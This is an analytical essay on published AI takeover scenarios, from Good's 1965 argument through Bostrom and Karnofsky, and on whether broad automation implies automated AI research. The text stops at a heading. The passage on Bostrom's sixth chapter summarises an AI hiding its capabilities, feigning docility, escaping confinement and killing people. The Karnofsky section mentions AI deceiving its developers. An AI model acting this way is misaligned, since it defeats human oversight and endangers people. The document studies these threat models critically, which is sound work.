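# How published AI takeover scenarios move from broad automation to self-improving AI research

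## Two kinds of automation and the assumption that links them

An AI takeover scenario describes how AI systems could gain more power over the world than people have, against the wishes of the people who built them. Many published scenarios have the same two stages. AI first reaches roughly human level, and later becomes superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI usually gets from the first stage to the second by taking over the research that produces better AI systems, and progress becomes too fast for the people who started it to keep up.

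That story has a gap, because "human level" refers to work in general, and AI research is one small and rather odd kind of work. An AI that can do most people's jobs might or might not be able to do an AI researcher's job.

*Broad automation* means AI that can do most paid work, where "most" can be measured by jobs or by wages. Counting by jobs weights a cashier and a surgeon equally, while counting by wages weights the surgeon several times more. If the lower-paid 60% of workers in an economy earn 35% of all wages, AI that can do only those workers' jobs could do 60% of paid work measured by jobs but 35% measured by wages. It would therefore meet the definition only when measured by jobs.

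The word "able" also matters, because broad automation concerns only the capability, so a world could have it while almost everyone still goes to work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes when a capability first exists from when it spreads into ordinary products and when the economy measurably changes. It notes that productivity gains in US manufacturing trailed the first adoption of electric power by two to four decades.

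*Frontier AI research* is the work at leading AI companies that produces the next most capable models. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives a similar definition: the research programmes and activities that go into designing and scaling the most advanced general-purpose models. The term excludes most of what people call AI research, including nearly all academic papers and banks' work on fraud detection.

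*Self-improving AI research* is a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round. People can remain involved for a long time. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI already helps to write code, design experiments and supply training data for its successors. Forecasters worry about the point at which AI automates all or nearly all of the process.

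### What an AI researcher does

Official statistics are little help in describing frontier AI research. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes about 1,000 occupations task by task, and economists use it to estimate how much of the economy AI could automate. Its nearest entry is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose first listed task is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. That description is too general to distinguish frontier AI research from most other computing work, so it is almost impossible to tell whether an estimate of broad automation based on O\*NET includes it.

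Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposed a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six categories (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate), each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A rating of 3 means AI does large chunks of the task under close human direction, and a 5 means it does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch presents the list as a first attempt and the ratings as subjective.

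Four parts of AI research matter most for takeover scenarios. The first is choosing experiments, which requires what researchers call research taste, the skill of deciding which questions are worth pursuing and what the results mean. The second is writing the code. The third is running the experiments, which compete for a limited stock of chips. This part also includes duller work, such as watching a training run for faults and fixing them. The fourth is interpreting the results, which includes judging whether a gain is real and whether it will hold in a model a hundred times larger.

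These parts take up very unequal amounts of time. The researchers interviewed in 2024 for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described hypotheses and planning as vital but as a fairly small share of a project's hours. They differed greatly on how much automation to expect, but agreed that over the next five years it would centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. So AI could do most of the hours of work in a research project while people still decide what to work on.

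Popular measures of AI progress have a similar limitation. METR's *time horizon* is the time skilled humans need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI objects that the underlying benchmarks leave out much of what makes research hard, such as working on five projects at once, in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success.

### Why neither kind of automation implies the other

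Suppose, for illustration, that 8,000 people in a labour force of 160 million do frontier AI research. AI could then do the jobs of the other 99.995% and still be unable to do theirs. AI that can do "most" jobs might do only 51% of them. That would leave some 78 million people in jobs it can't do, and the 8,000 researchers could easily be among them.

Frontier researchers' share is still small when measured by wages. If they earn ten times the average wage, they account for about 0.05% of all wages. If they earn a hundred times the average, they account for about 0.5%.

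Conversely, AI could do the work of all 8,000 researchers and leave the other 159,992,000 jobs untouched. This could happen because AI research is done almost entirely on computers, while much paid work involves lifting, driving, cooking or looking after people. Slow progress in robotics would therefore delay broad automation but have little effect on the automation of AI research.

None of this makes it improbable that AI able to do most paid work can also do frontier AI research, a claim this report calls the *inclusion assumption*. But the claim needs an argument. A decent one is that the skills frontier research needs (programming, reading, planning, statistics) are used throughout the economy, and a system general enough to learn thousands of occupations could probably learn AI research too.

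The argument against this assumption is that the jobs AI can't yet do wouldn't be a random sample, and frontier AI research could be among them. Companies hire frontier researchers for rare ability, the work changes every few months, and it can take a long time to tell good judgment from bad. An AI could outperform the typical worker in most occupations without being able to outperform the best people in an unusually hard one.

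Companies' incentives may also lead them to automate AI research earlier than other work. Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that everyone serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate one job, AI research, and that other work matters to them mainly as a way to raise or earn money. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, drew on interviews with 25 AI researchers and likewise found that top companies increasingly prioritize programming and AI research. This evidence concerns companies' aims and doesn't establish that they will achieve them. If they do, AI research will be automated before most other work, and nobody will need to infer research ability from broad automation.

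### Inclusion and speed-up

Scenarios that make the inclusion assumption often also make the *speed-up assumption*, which is that automated AI research would greatly accelerate AI progress. The inclusion assumption covers only what AI can do, not how fast progress would then be. A scenario normally needs both assumptions to get from broad automation to superintelligence through AI research.

Each can hold without the other. Suppose coding and debugging fill 70% of a researcher's hours, and an AI with no research taste takes over all of that work. The researcher can then spend the whole week on the remaining 30% and complete 1/0.3, or about 3.3 times, as many projects, if there are enough chips to run them. Paleka argues more generally in *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* that the gains from speeding up human researchers are large, and that AI can deliver them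 without inventing anything new in machine learning.

In the reverse case, AI can do the entire job, and a company replaces 8,000 researchers with 80,000 AI copies of equal skill. The number of chips stays the same, so each copy gets a tenth of the computing power that each human had. Progress may speed up somewhat, through fewer bugs and better-chosen experiments, but not necessarily tenfold. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers named these gains but also obstacles, including the shortage of computing power for large experiments and the time that experiments take to run.

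Readers can easily mistake evidence for one assumption for evidence for the other. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), published in *Fortune*, summarises figures that OpenAI released in September 2026. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' effort for every workday of human labour. Experiments per researcher had reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025.

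According to the same account, people at OpenAI still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to scale up, so the ratio of 3.1 to 4.1 does not mean that AI does three quarters of the research there. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the work that researchers handed to agents, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The figures show that researchers use AI heavily for the parts of the job they delegate, which is relevant to speed-up, but they provide little evidence that AI can do the whole job.

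These measures are indirect even for speed-up, because they track effort and experiments rather than progress. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, illustrates the difference. If computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity is a much smaller achievement, because doubling research inputs need not double progress. Anthropic (2026) added the clarification in April, after readers pointed out that the earlier wording could mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity.

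AI companies now distinguish between what AI can do and how fast AI progresses. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Either condition is enough, so an announcement that a model had crossed the threshold wouldn't by itself show whether AI could do the researchers' jobs.

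Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* is clearer here because it has two separate levels. The first is for AI whose use has substantially accelerated progress beyond historical rates. The second is for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost, and Google recommends tighter security for this level. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, as quoted in the critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, is another that can be met in either of two ways: a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a much faster jump from one model generation to the next.

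### How the word AGI can hide the step

Much of the confusion comes from the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has many definitions. The best known, from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This describes broad automation, but also requires that the systems be highly autonomous and outperform humans rather than match them. It doesn't mention AI research. Sarma and colleagues observe that it also leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means.

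By this definition, AGI outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. AI research is economically valuable work, but it doesn't follow that AGI outperforms humans at it, because AI research could be one of the exceptions. Scenarios rarely make this inference explicitly. More often, they introduce AGI as a system that can do people's jobs, then describe it redesigning itself in the next paragraph.

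*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines "Recursive AI" as AI that can "independently conduct the entire AI R&D lifecycle" and so create markedly more advanced systems without human input. The paper lists it separately from AGI, which is AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. The paper adds that some of the types of AI on the list can arrive before or after AGI.

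Hendrycks and colleagues measure AGI by scoring AI on ten abilities, such as reading and writing, working memory and speed, worth 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. No part of the score tests AI research. Even a score of 100%, which means matching a well-educated adult, would not show whether an AI could do a frontier researcher's job, since very few well-educated adults could do it.

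At the opposite extreme, Sarma and colleagues describe a definition that requires AI to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI research is a cognitive task, so AI that meets this definition can do it, unless research is one of the few exceptions that "virtually all" allows. The definition is legitimate, but it leaves open whether and when such a system will exist, and evidence about AI in ordinary jobs can't answer that without the inclusion assumption.

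People also disagree about whether a given model meets a given definition. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra described one such dispute in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The writer Dean Ball had suggested that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, met OpenAI's definition of AGI. Cotra disagreed, and gave the example that the model couldn't yet run a vending machine at a profit. Cotra wrote that readers interpret phrases like "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" in very different ways, and that forecasters would do better to name concrete milestones.

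### Five questions for a takeover scenario

The remedy is to ask the same questions about every scenario. Candidates include I. J. Good's 1965 argument, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Holden Karnofsky's and Cotra's writings from 2021 and 2022, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), and *AI 2027* with its takeoff forecast (April 2025).

1. What is the general milestone? It might be most jobs, most wages, all remote work or every intellectual activity.
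2. Where does AI research enter the story?
3. What form does the inclusion assumption take? An author may argue for it, openly grant that it is an assumption, build it into a definition or a training target, or only narrate it.
4. What evidence does the author offer, and does it bear on inclusion or on speed-up?
5. Which comes first, broad automation or automated AI research?

The third question needs the most care. An author who argues for inclusion gives readers a reason they can test for why AI that can do other work could also do AI research. An author who grants inclusion without arguing for it leaves readers to judge how likely it is. Building inclusion into a definition makes it true of the AI in the story, but also makes that AI harder to build. If a company trains its models specifically to do AI research, the ability comes from that training and needn't come from general competence.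 Narration is the weakest form, because the AI starts doing research on some date and the author gives no reason to expect it.

The answer to the fifth question can change how much the others matter. A scenario in which automated AI research comes first doesn't need the inclusion assumption, so it would be unfair to fault it for leaving that assumption undefended. It depends instead on the reverse claim, that AI which is good at AI research can improve itself until it is good at nearly everything else.

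## Good's 1965 argument and Bostrom's Superintelligence, 1965–2014

### An argument that depends on the word "all"

I. J. Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the classic argument about self-improving AI research in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good predicted such a machine by 2000. Leopold Aschenbrenner was still quoting the argument in 2024, in *Situational Awareness*.

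The argument takes up only a few lines, and Good left some of its steps unstated. In full it runs roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at designing machines.
4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine.
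5. Therefore that machine can design a better machine than itself.
6. The better machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.

Step 3, the inclusion assumption, is true by definition here, because a machine that was bad at AI research wouldn't be ultraintelligent. The definition is very demanding, though. A machine that did 95% of paid work better than people, whether measured by jobs or wages, would still fall short if it wrote poor novels or poor machine-learning papers.

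If step 1 said "most" instead of "every", step 3 would no longer follow, because machine design could be an exception. The exceptions will be the activities that are hardest for machines, not a random selection. The inference probably feels safe because someone who knew only that a machine surpasses people at nineteen of twenty intellectual activities might put the chance that machine design is among the nineteen at 95%. If "most" means only eleven of the twenty, the chance is 55% even if the exceptions are random.

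The later steps also have gaps. Good compared the machine with "any man", meaning one person at a time, but the designers in step 4 would probably be a large team. A machine could outperform each of a company's researchers and still achieve less than all of them together, unless its owners could afford to run many copies. Step 5 also requires that a better design exists and that the machine has the materials and time to build it.

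Good offered no evidence that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines, because his definition already included that ability. The evidence in his article concerns whether anyone could build such a machine. He thought designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he proposed a theory of how groups of neurons represent meaning and memory.

### Design ability as a premise

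The philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument with explicit premises in *The Singularity* (2010). He distinguished three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argued that AI would arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+, barring "defeaters" such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead.

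Chalmers's argument doesn't require AI at the average human level to do any AI research. He got from AI to AI+ by claiming that people will build AI with an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve. Nearly every program gets better after its first version, and he saw no reason why AI should be different. (Copying a human brain into software is an exception, because a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original.) Human researchers could make all of these improvements, so Chalmers could start with a machine that does ordinary people's jobs without assuming that it could also do AI research.

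AI takes over the design work only when it is more intelligent than any person. From there, Chalmers relied on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regarded it as the argument's most crucial assumption. It combines inclusion with much of the speed-up assumption, because greater intelligence must make a system better at AI design, and by enough to keep the process going.

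Chalmers listed several ways in which the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Returns might also diminish, with a 10% improvement leading to a 5% improvement and then to 2.5%. If the gains keep halving, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. If every generation is instead 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the machine that started the series.

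He then wrote a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence, because many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing. This version needs a "self-amplifying" capacity, meaning that a system with more of it can create systems with proportionately more of it again. His example was programming ability. Good derived the ability to create better systems from a definition, but here it is a premise that a reader can deny.

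This version can also begin with a system well below human level at most things, provided it can improve itself or design better successors, although Chalmers thought it wasn't obvious that such systems could exist. AI research would then come before broad automation, and the difficulty would be showing that other abilities improve too. Programming ability might explode while the ability to solve scientific problems, wage war or make peace did not improve. Chalmers called the extent of such correlations "a substantive open question". He suspected that enough abilities would follow, partly because a system that is brilliant at design could build other systems with the abilities it lacks.

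Chalmers also distinguished the intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985. Suppose that processor speed doubles every two years and that human-level AI takes over processor design. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. If physics allowed it, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. The argument assumes that human-level AI can design processors, but it doesn't require the AI to become more intelligent than people.

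### A survey of most professions

Four years after Chalmers's article, Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published a book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014). The book uses two starting points that put broad automation and AI research in opposite orders.

Bostrom's opening chapter starts with broad automation. It reports surveys that he ran with the philosopher Vincent Müller about "human-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". The respondents came from two conferences (one on the philosophy and theory of AI, the other on artificial general intelligence), the Greek association for AI, and a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers. They gave the years by which they thought such a machine would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, assuming that no major disruption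 held science back. The medians were as follows.

| Group | 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Artificial general intelligence conference | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited researchers | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All groups combined | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

This milestone is broad automation, measured by the number of professions rather than jobs or wages, so a profession with 8,000 members counts as much as one with 8 million. The standard within each profession is modest. A typical human can't do surgery, so "typical" presumably refers to a typical surgeon or plumber. Leading AI companies don't hire typical researchers, so an AI could meet the standard for research without matching the researchers they employ.

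Respondents also estimated how soon superintelligence would follow. The combined sample gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The most-cited researchers gave lower estimates of 5% and 50%. Bostrom thought an early arrival more likely than the respondents did, but he warned against drawing strong conclusions from the samples because they were small and possibly unrepresentative.

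These answers are hard to use as evidence about inclusion. Someone who said 5% might have thought that a machine able to carry out most professions couldn't do AI research, or that it could but progress would still take decades. Someone who gave a high figure might have expected human researchers to do the work, as in Chalmers's step from AI to AI+. Later surveys asked about AI researchers' jobs separately.

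### AI design comes first in the takeover story

Bostrom's sixth chapter, which contains his takeover scenario, doesn't mention most professions. It has four phases:

1. *Pre-criticality.* Scientists build a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own intelligence. At first, human programmers do most of the heavy lifting.
2. *Recursive self-improvement.* The seed AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. It then improves the very thing that does the improving, its capability soars, and it uses its skill at AI design to develop all the other abilities it needs.
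3. *Covert preparation.* The AI makes a long-term plan and hides how capable it has become. It may pretend to be docile, talk or hack its way out of confinement, and acquire money and computing power.
4. *Overt implementation.* The AI no longer needs secrecy. It might kill people directly with weapons it has developed, or destroy their habitat as a side effect of enormous construction projects.

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI becomes better than its programmers at designing AI before he describes it as skilled at strategy, persuasion or hacking. He doesn't say that it has replaced any other workers by then. In an earlier chapter, he says more explicitly that an intelligence explosion could start from a system that is below human level in most respects but has "a domain-specific talent for coding and AI research".

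But that chapter leaves both orders open. A seed AI has to understand its own workings well enough to redesign them. Bostrom wrote that this understanding could come from general intelligence across many domains, or from crossing a threshold in one especially relevant domain, such as computer science or mathematics. He needs the inclusion assumption only if the understanding comes from general intelligence.

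Bostrom also listed the skills that matter for gaining power, separating AI research from other work. "Intelligence amplification" covers AI programming and related research. "Economic productivity" covers the skills needed for economically valuable intellectual work. An AI has a "superpower" if it sufficiently excels at one of these tasks, and he thought a system could conceivably have some superpowers and lack others. In his diagram of the takeover, economic productivity appears in brackets, as if it were optional.

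This order depends on the reverse claim, that an AI good at AI research can acquire nearly every other ability. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book, gave the example of an AI using strong research skills to build its own social skills. Bostrom offered little support for the claim. He suggested that any one of the superpowers is probably "AI-complete", meaning that creating it is as hard as creating general AI. He also observed that an AI engineer might need a wide range of faculties to interpret users' requests, foresee how a design would behave in the real world and deal with unexpected faults. Both points suggest that a very good AI researcher would already be fairly general, but he didn't show that it could quickly acquire the abilities it still lacked.

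Some abilities may depend on practice as much as on intelligence. One participant in the reading group objected that people learn mainly from experience and setbacks, and that reading quickly is no substitute. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quoted, questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't dominate the world. Bostrom could answer that his AI needs only a few strategically useful skills, and that one human accomplice might be enough for it to start acting outside the computer.

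### Where the equation assumes inclusion

Bostrom's fourth chapter is about the speed of the transition to superintelligence, which he called the takeoff. It starts at the "human baseline", the intellectual ability of a representative adult with access to modern information and tools, and ends at strong superintelligence, a level far beyond the combined ability of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one.

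He summarised the dynamics in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort each unit of improvement takes. Bostrom added that the equation is only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure these quantities.

The effort to improve the system comes from the system itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. At the human baseline, most of this effort still comes from people. The *crossover* is the point where the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else combined. After that, each gain in ability adds substantially to the effort behind the next gain.

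Bostrom's simplest example has constant recalcitrance, no outside help, and an AI that devotes all its intelligence to improving itself. He therefore set the system's optimization power equal to its intelligence, which makes intelligence grow exponentially. But the equality is an assumption about AI research, because a system's contribution to AI design depends on its skill at AI design, which might have little to do with its other abilities.

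A small extension of the example makes this easier to see. Let *I* be the system's intelligence, with the human baseline equal to 1, and suppose that outside researchers alone raise it by 1 a year. Let *a* be the rate at which the system converts intelligence into useful work on AI design. With constant recalcitrance, and time *t* in years:

d*I*/d*t* = 1 + *aI*

If *a* is zero, the solution is the straight line *I* = 1 + *t*. If *a* is 0.1, a system at the human baseline contributes a tenth as much as all the outside researchers, and the solution is *I* = 11e^(0.1*t*) − 10.

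| Years after the human baseline | No contribution to AI design (*a* = 0) | Contribution in proportion to ability (*a* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 11 | 20 |
| 20 | 21 | 71 |
| 40 | 41 | 591 |

The system with *a* = 0 could be a superb lawyer, accountant and radiologist, but its progress would still be linear because none of that skill goes into improving it. The other system passes the crossover after about six years, when its intelligence reaches 10. The two still differ by less than a factor of two after ten years, so observers might take a long time to tell which kind of system they had.

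One complication is that a machine that can't do AI research but is good at most other work could earn a fortune, which its owners could spend on researchers and chips. If outside effort grew in proportion to the machine's ability, growth would again be exponential, without any inclusion assumption. Bostrom noted that a promising project may attract more investment, and that an AI with the right strategic skills could make itself the focus of human researchers' work. Unlike self-improvement, this route is limited by the supply of good AI researchers, since new ones take years to train.

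Bostrom's more dramatic example assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. Before the crossover, constant human effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. At the crossover, the system's own effort matches that of its human developers, and the next doubling takes only 7.5 months. Capacity has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and, in the model, becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom presented the example as an illustration and pointed out that physical limits would keep capacity finite.

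### Evidence for speed and evidence for inclusion

Most of the evidence in that chapter is about recalcitrance. Bostrom argued that improvement might be unusually easy just after an AI reaches the human baseline, for several reasons:

- *Hardware.* The AI's owners could run more copies or buy faster machines. He estimated that a project running on a personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for a million dollars, although one that already needed a supercomputer couldn't expand so cheaply.
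- *Content.* An AI that read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at computer speed, could get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks.
- *A missing insight.* If one idea had been holding the field back, finding it might take AI from below human level to far above it in a single jump.

All of this concerns how fast an AI would improve and does not show that an AI at the human baseline could do AI research. Buying more chips or giving the system more books requires no research talent from the AI.

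The closest thing to an argument that broad automation includes AI research is a picture Bostrom borrowed from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. People imagine a long scale of intelligence with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the two humans are in almost the same place. Bostrom used this picture to argue that AI could pass quickly from the bottom of the human range to the top. If he is right, the gap between a typical worker and a leading AI researcher is also small, and AI that could do most jobs would soon be able to do AI research, if it couldn't already.

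Yudkowsky's scale works only if abilities rise together along a single line. Bostrom himself gave a reason to doubt this, since he expected early AIs to be alien, with cognitive strengths and weaknesses very different from people's. Such a system might be far above Einstein at some tasks and below the village idiot at others. Its position on the scale would then be a poor guide to its skill at AI research.

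Bostrom's idea of AI research is also dated. He thought someone with the right insight could probably, in principle, write a seed AI on an ordinary personal computer of the time, though he considered it unlikely that anyone would do so soon. That kind of research is mostly thinking, whereas frontier AI research also depends on experiments and scarce chips.

### Doubts about the explosion

Katja Grace, who ran the reading group, found the case for a fast takeoff weak, but she didn't claim its conclusion was false. Her main objection was that Bostrom's sources of easy improvement would probably be gone by the time they were needed. An AI that can read like a person will presumably have become good at reading by reading, so the internet is unlikely to be new to it. A project that could cheaply buy more computing power would normally have done so already. More generally, developers will use whatever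 helps them reach human level instead of saving it for afterwards.

The history of language models since then supports Grace's point about content. Companies trained their models on huge amounts of text long before those models could do a professional's job, so there was no large store of unread text left to absorb at the human baseline.

A participant in the group suggested in reply that an AI below some threshold may be unable to use a resource at all, so that its first success would bring a large gain that had been accumulating. The same person conceded that this only moves the problem, because the sharpness of the threshold then needs explaining. A human-level AI might also earn or steal resources that its developers never had, but that would matter much more to a few people in a basement than to a government project with an enormous budget.

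Having discounted those sources of easy improvement, Grace argued that a fast takeoff has to depend on a huge increase in optimization power. She accepted that interest and funding would grow as a project began to succeed, but said this happens often, and such projects don't usually end up rivalling the rest of the world at producing what they need. Bostrom didn't estimate how much effort the crossover would take, so it is hard to say whether an AI that matched a good researcher would be near the crossover or very far from it.

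The philosopher David Thorstad made a broader attack. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, granted that AI might approach human intelligence and objected to the growth that is supposed to follow. His starting point was that sustained exponential or faster growth, continuing until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He then gave four reasons to expect growth to slow down:

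- *Good ideas become harder to find.* In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one.
- *Bottlenecks.* If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.
- *Physical constraints.* Chips overheat, factories cost billions of dollars, and transistors are already close to the size of atoms.
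- *Weak returns to computing power.* In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in performance.

Thorstad anticipated the reply that AI systems doing research would escape the problems human researchers face. He agreed that it would help that they can keep more knowledge in mind than people can. But he argued that ideas become scarce because of the problem being studied, whoever is studying it. People have already found the easy ideas, so even a more capable researcher would be left with the harder ones.

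Bostrom had a partial answer ten years earlier, when he wrote that a fast takeoff doesn't require low recalcitrance if optimization power grows quickly enough. In the semiconductor industry, for example, research became about eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, but the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling because companies spent so much more on research. If AI systems could do the research, copying them might supply that extra effort much more cheaply than training people.

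Bostrom's own equation implies that an AI's ability to do AI research is not enough for an intelligence explosion. The difficulty of the research, which he calls recalcitrance, must also rise more slowly than that ability. If an AI contributes to AI design in proportion to its intelligence but recalcitrance rises in the same proportion, the two cancel out and growth is linear, as it is for the brilliant lawyer with no talent for AI research. Bostrom had little evidence on whether recalcitrance would rise more slowly.

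Bostrom drew what evidence he had from Moore's law, the long-running doubling of transistor counts. He chose an 18-month doubling to roughly match historical progress in hardware and software, and he assumed constant human effort behind it. Thorstad replied that effort had been rising steeply, so recalcitrance must have been rising too. The disagreement depends heavily on the choice of scale. Transistor counts grew about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, if they doubled every two years, while research effort grew about eighteenfold. The effort behind each *additional transistor* therefore fell enormously, while the effort behind each *doubling* rose. Bostrom is nearly right if intelligence grows in proportion to the number of transistors, but Thorstad is nearly right if it rises by a fixed amount with each doubling.

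Thorstad considered it absurd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, as growth in line with transistor counts would imply. His complaint is fair, but his preferred measures also have arbitrary scales. In chess, every 400-point advantage in Elo rating multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers had already noted in 2010 that rescaling the measure of intelligence can make a successful version of the argument fail. METR's time horizon, which was not available when Thorstad wrote, partly avoids this problem by measuring ability in hours of skilled human work.

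Nearly all of these objections are about speed, but one of Thorstad's is about inclusion. Chalmers had defended the proportionality thesis by writing that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad accused him of conflating intelligence with design ability. He argued that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing yet much less capable of designing intelligent machines. Turing was also only one example, from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available.

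Chalmers's other version of the argument could avoid this problem by replacing intelligence with design ability throughout. Thorstad responded that the Turing example then fails for two reasons. The difference in design ability between Turing and an average person was probably large rather than small, and it isn't obvious that the machines he designed could design anything. This is a good objection to the example, but it doesn't rule out that later machines could have design ability, which people can test by giving AI systems research to do.

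Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis now start from AI's ability to do research. *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent philosophical critics, describes the hypothesis as the claim that a period of rapid technological progress will begin once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This formulation doesn't require inferring research ability from general intelligence or from success in most professions. It also requires much less of AI than Good's argument did, because an AI can contribute to research long before it can do all of it.

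## Karnofsky's research-automating AI and Cotra's takeover story, 2021–2022

### A milestone measured by research

Bostrom's survey asked when machines could carry out most human professions. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Holden Karnofsky asked instead about AI that could automate research. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk. The post is part of his "Most Important Century" series, in which he argued that this century could be the most important in history, most likely because advanced AI would bring explosive growth and scientific progress.

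Karnofsky's milestone is PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), which is AI that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology, whether as one system or many working together. He hoped the term would remove some of the baggage from debates about AGI, because he thought something narrower than AGI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

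A world with PASTA might still need people to cook, drive and look after the sick, so its automation needn't be broad, whether measured by jobs or by wages. Within research, though, the definition of PASTA is nearly as demanding as Good's, because it covers essentially all of the work.

Karnofsky wrote that PASTA could cause an explosion in science "particularly if" it were at least as good as people at finding better, cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems. That makes skill at AI research look like a further condition, although the definition of PASTA might seem to cover it already, since AI research is part of science and technology. Stating it separately is sensible because AI that automated chemistry, biology and engineering would speed up a great deal of science even if people still had to design the AI.

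If the condition holds, PASTA systems produce ideas, some of which lead to more PASTA systems, which produce more ideas. Karnofsky argued that existing computers hadn't started this loop, because innovation still depended on human minds and the human population grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves and run at different speeds.

Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. A PASTA system might edit its own mind until it was far more intelligent than people, but he thought that merely matching people at making more PASTA systems could be enough for explosive progress. His argument requires less capable AI than Bostrom's takeover scenario, in which the AI becomes better at AI design than its programmers. Karnofsky worried that developers might not know what goals such systems had picked up in training. Systems with goals of their own might deceive people, outnumber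 them or build better weapons.

### How people might build PASTA

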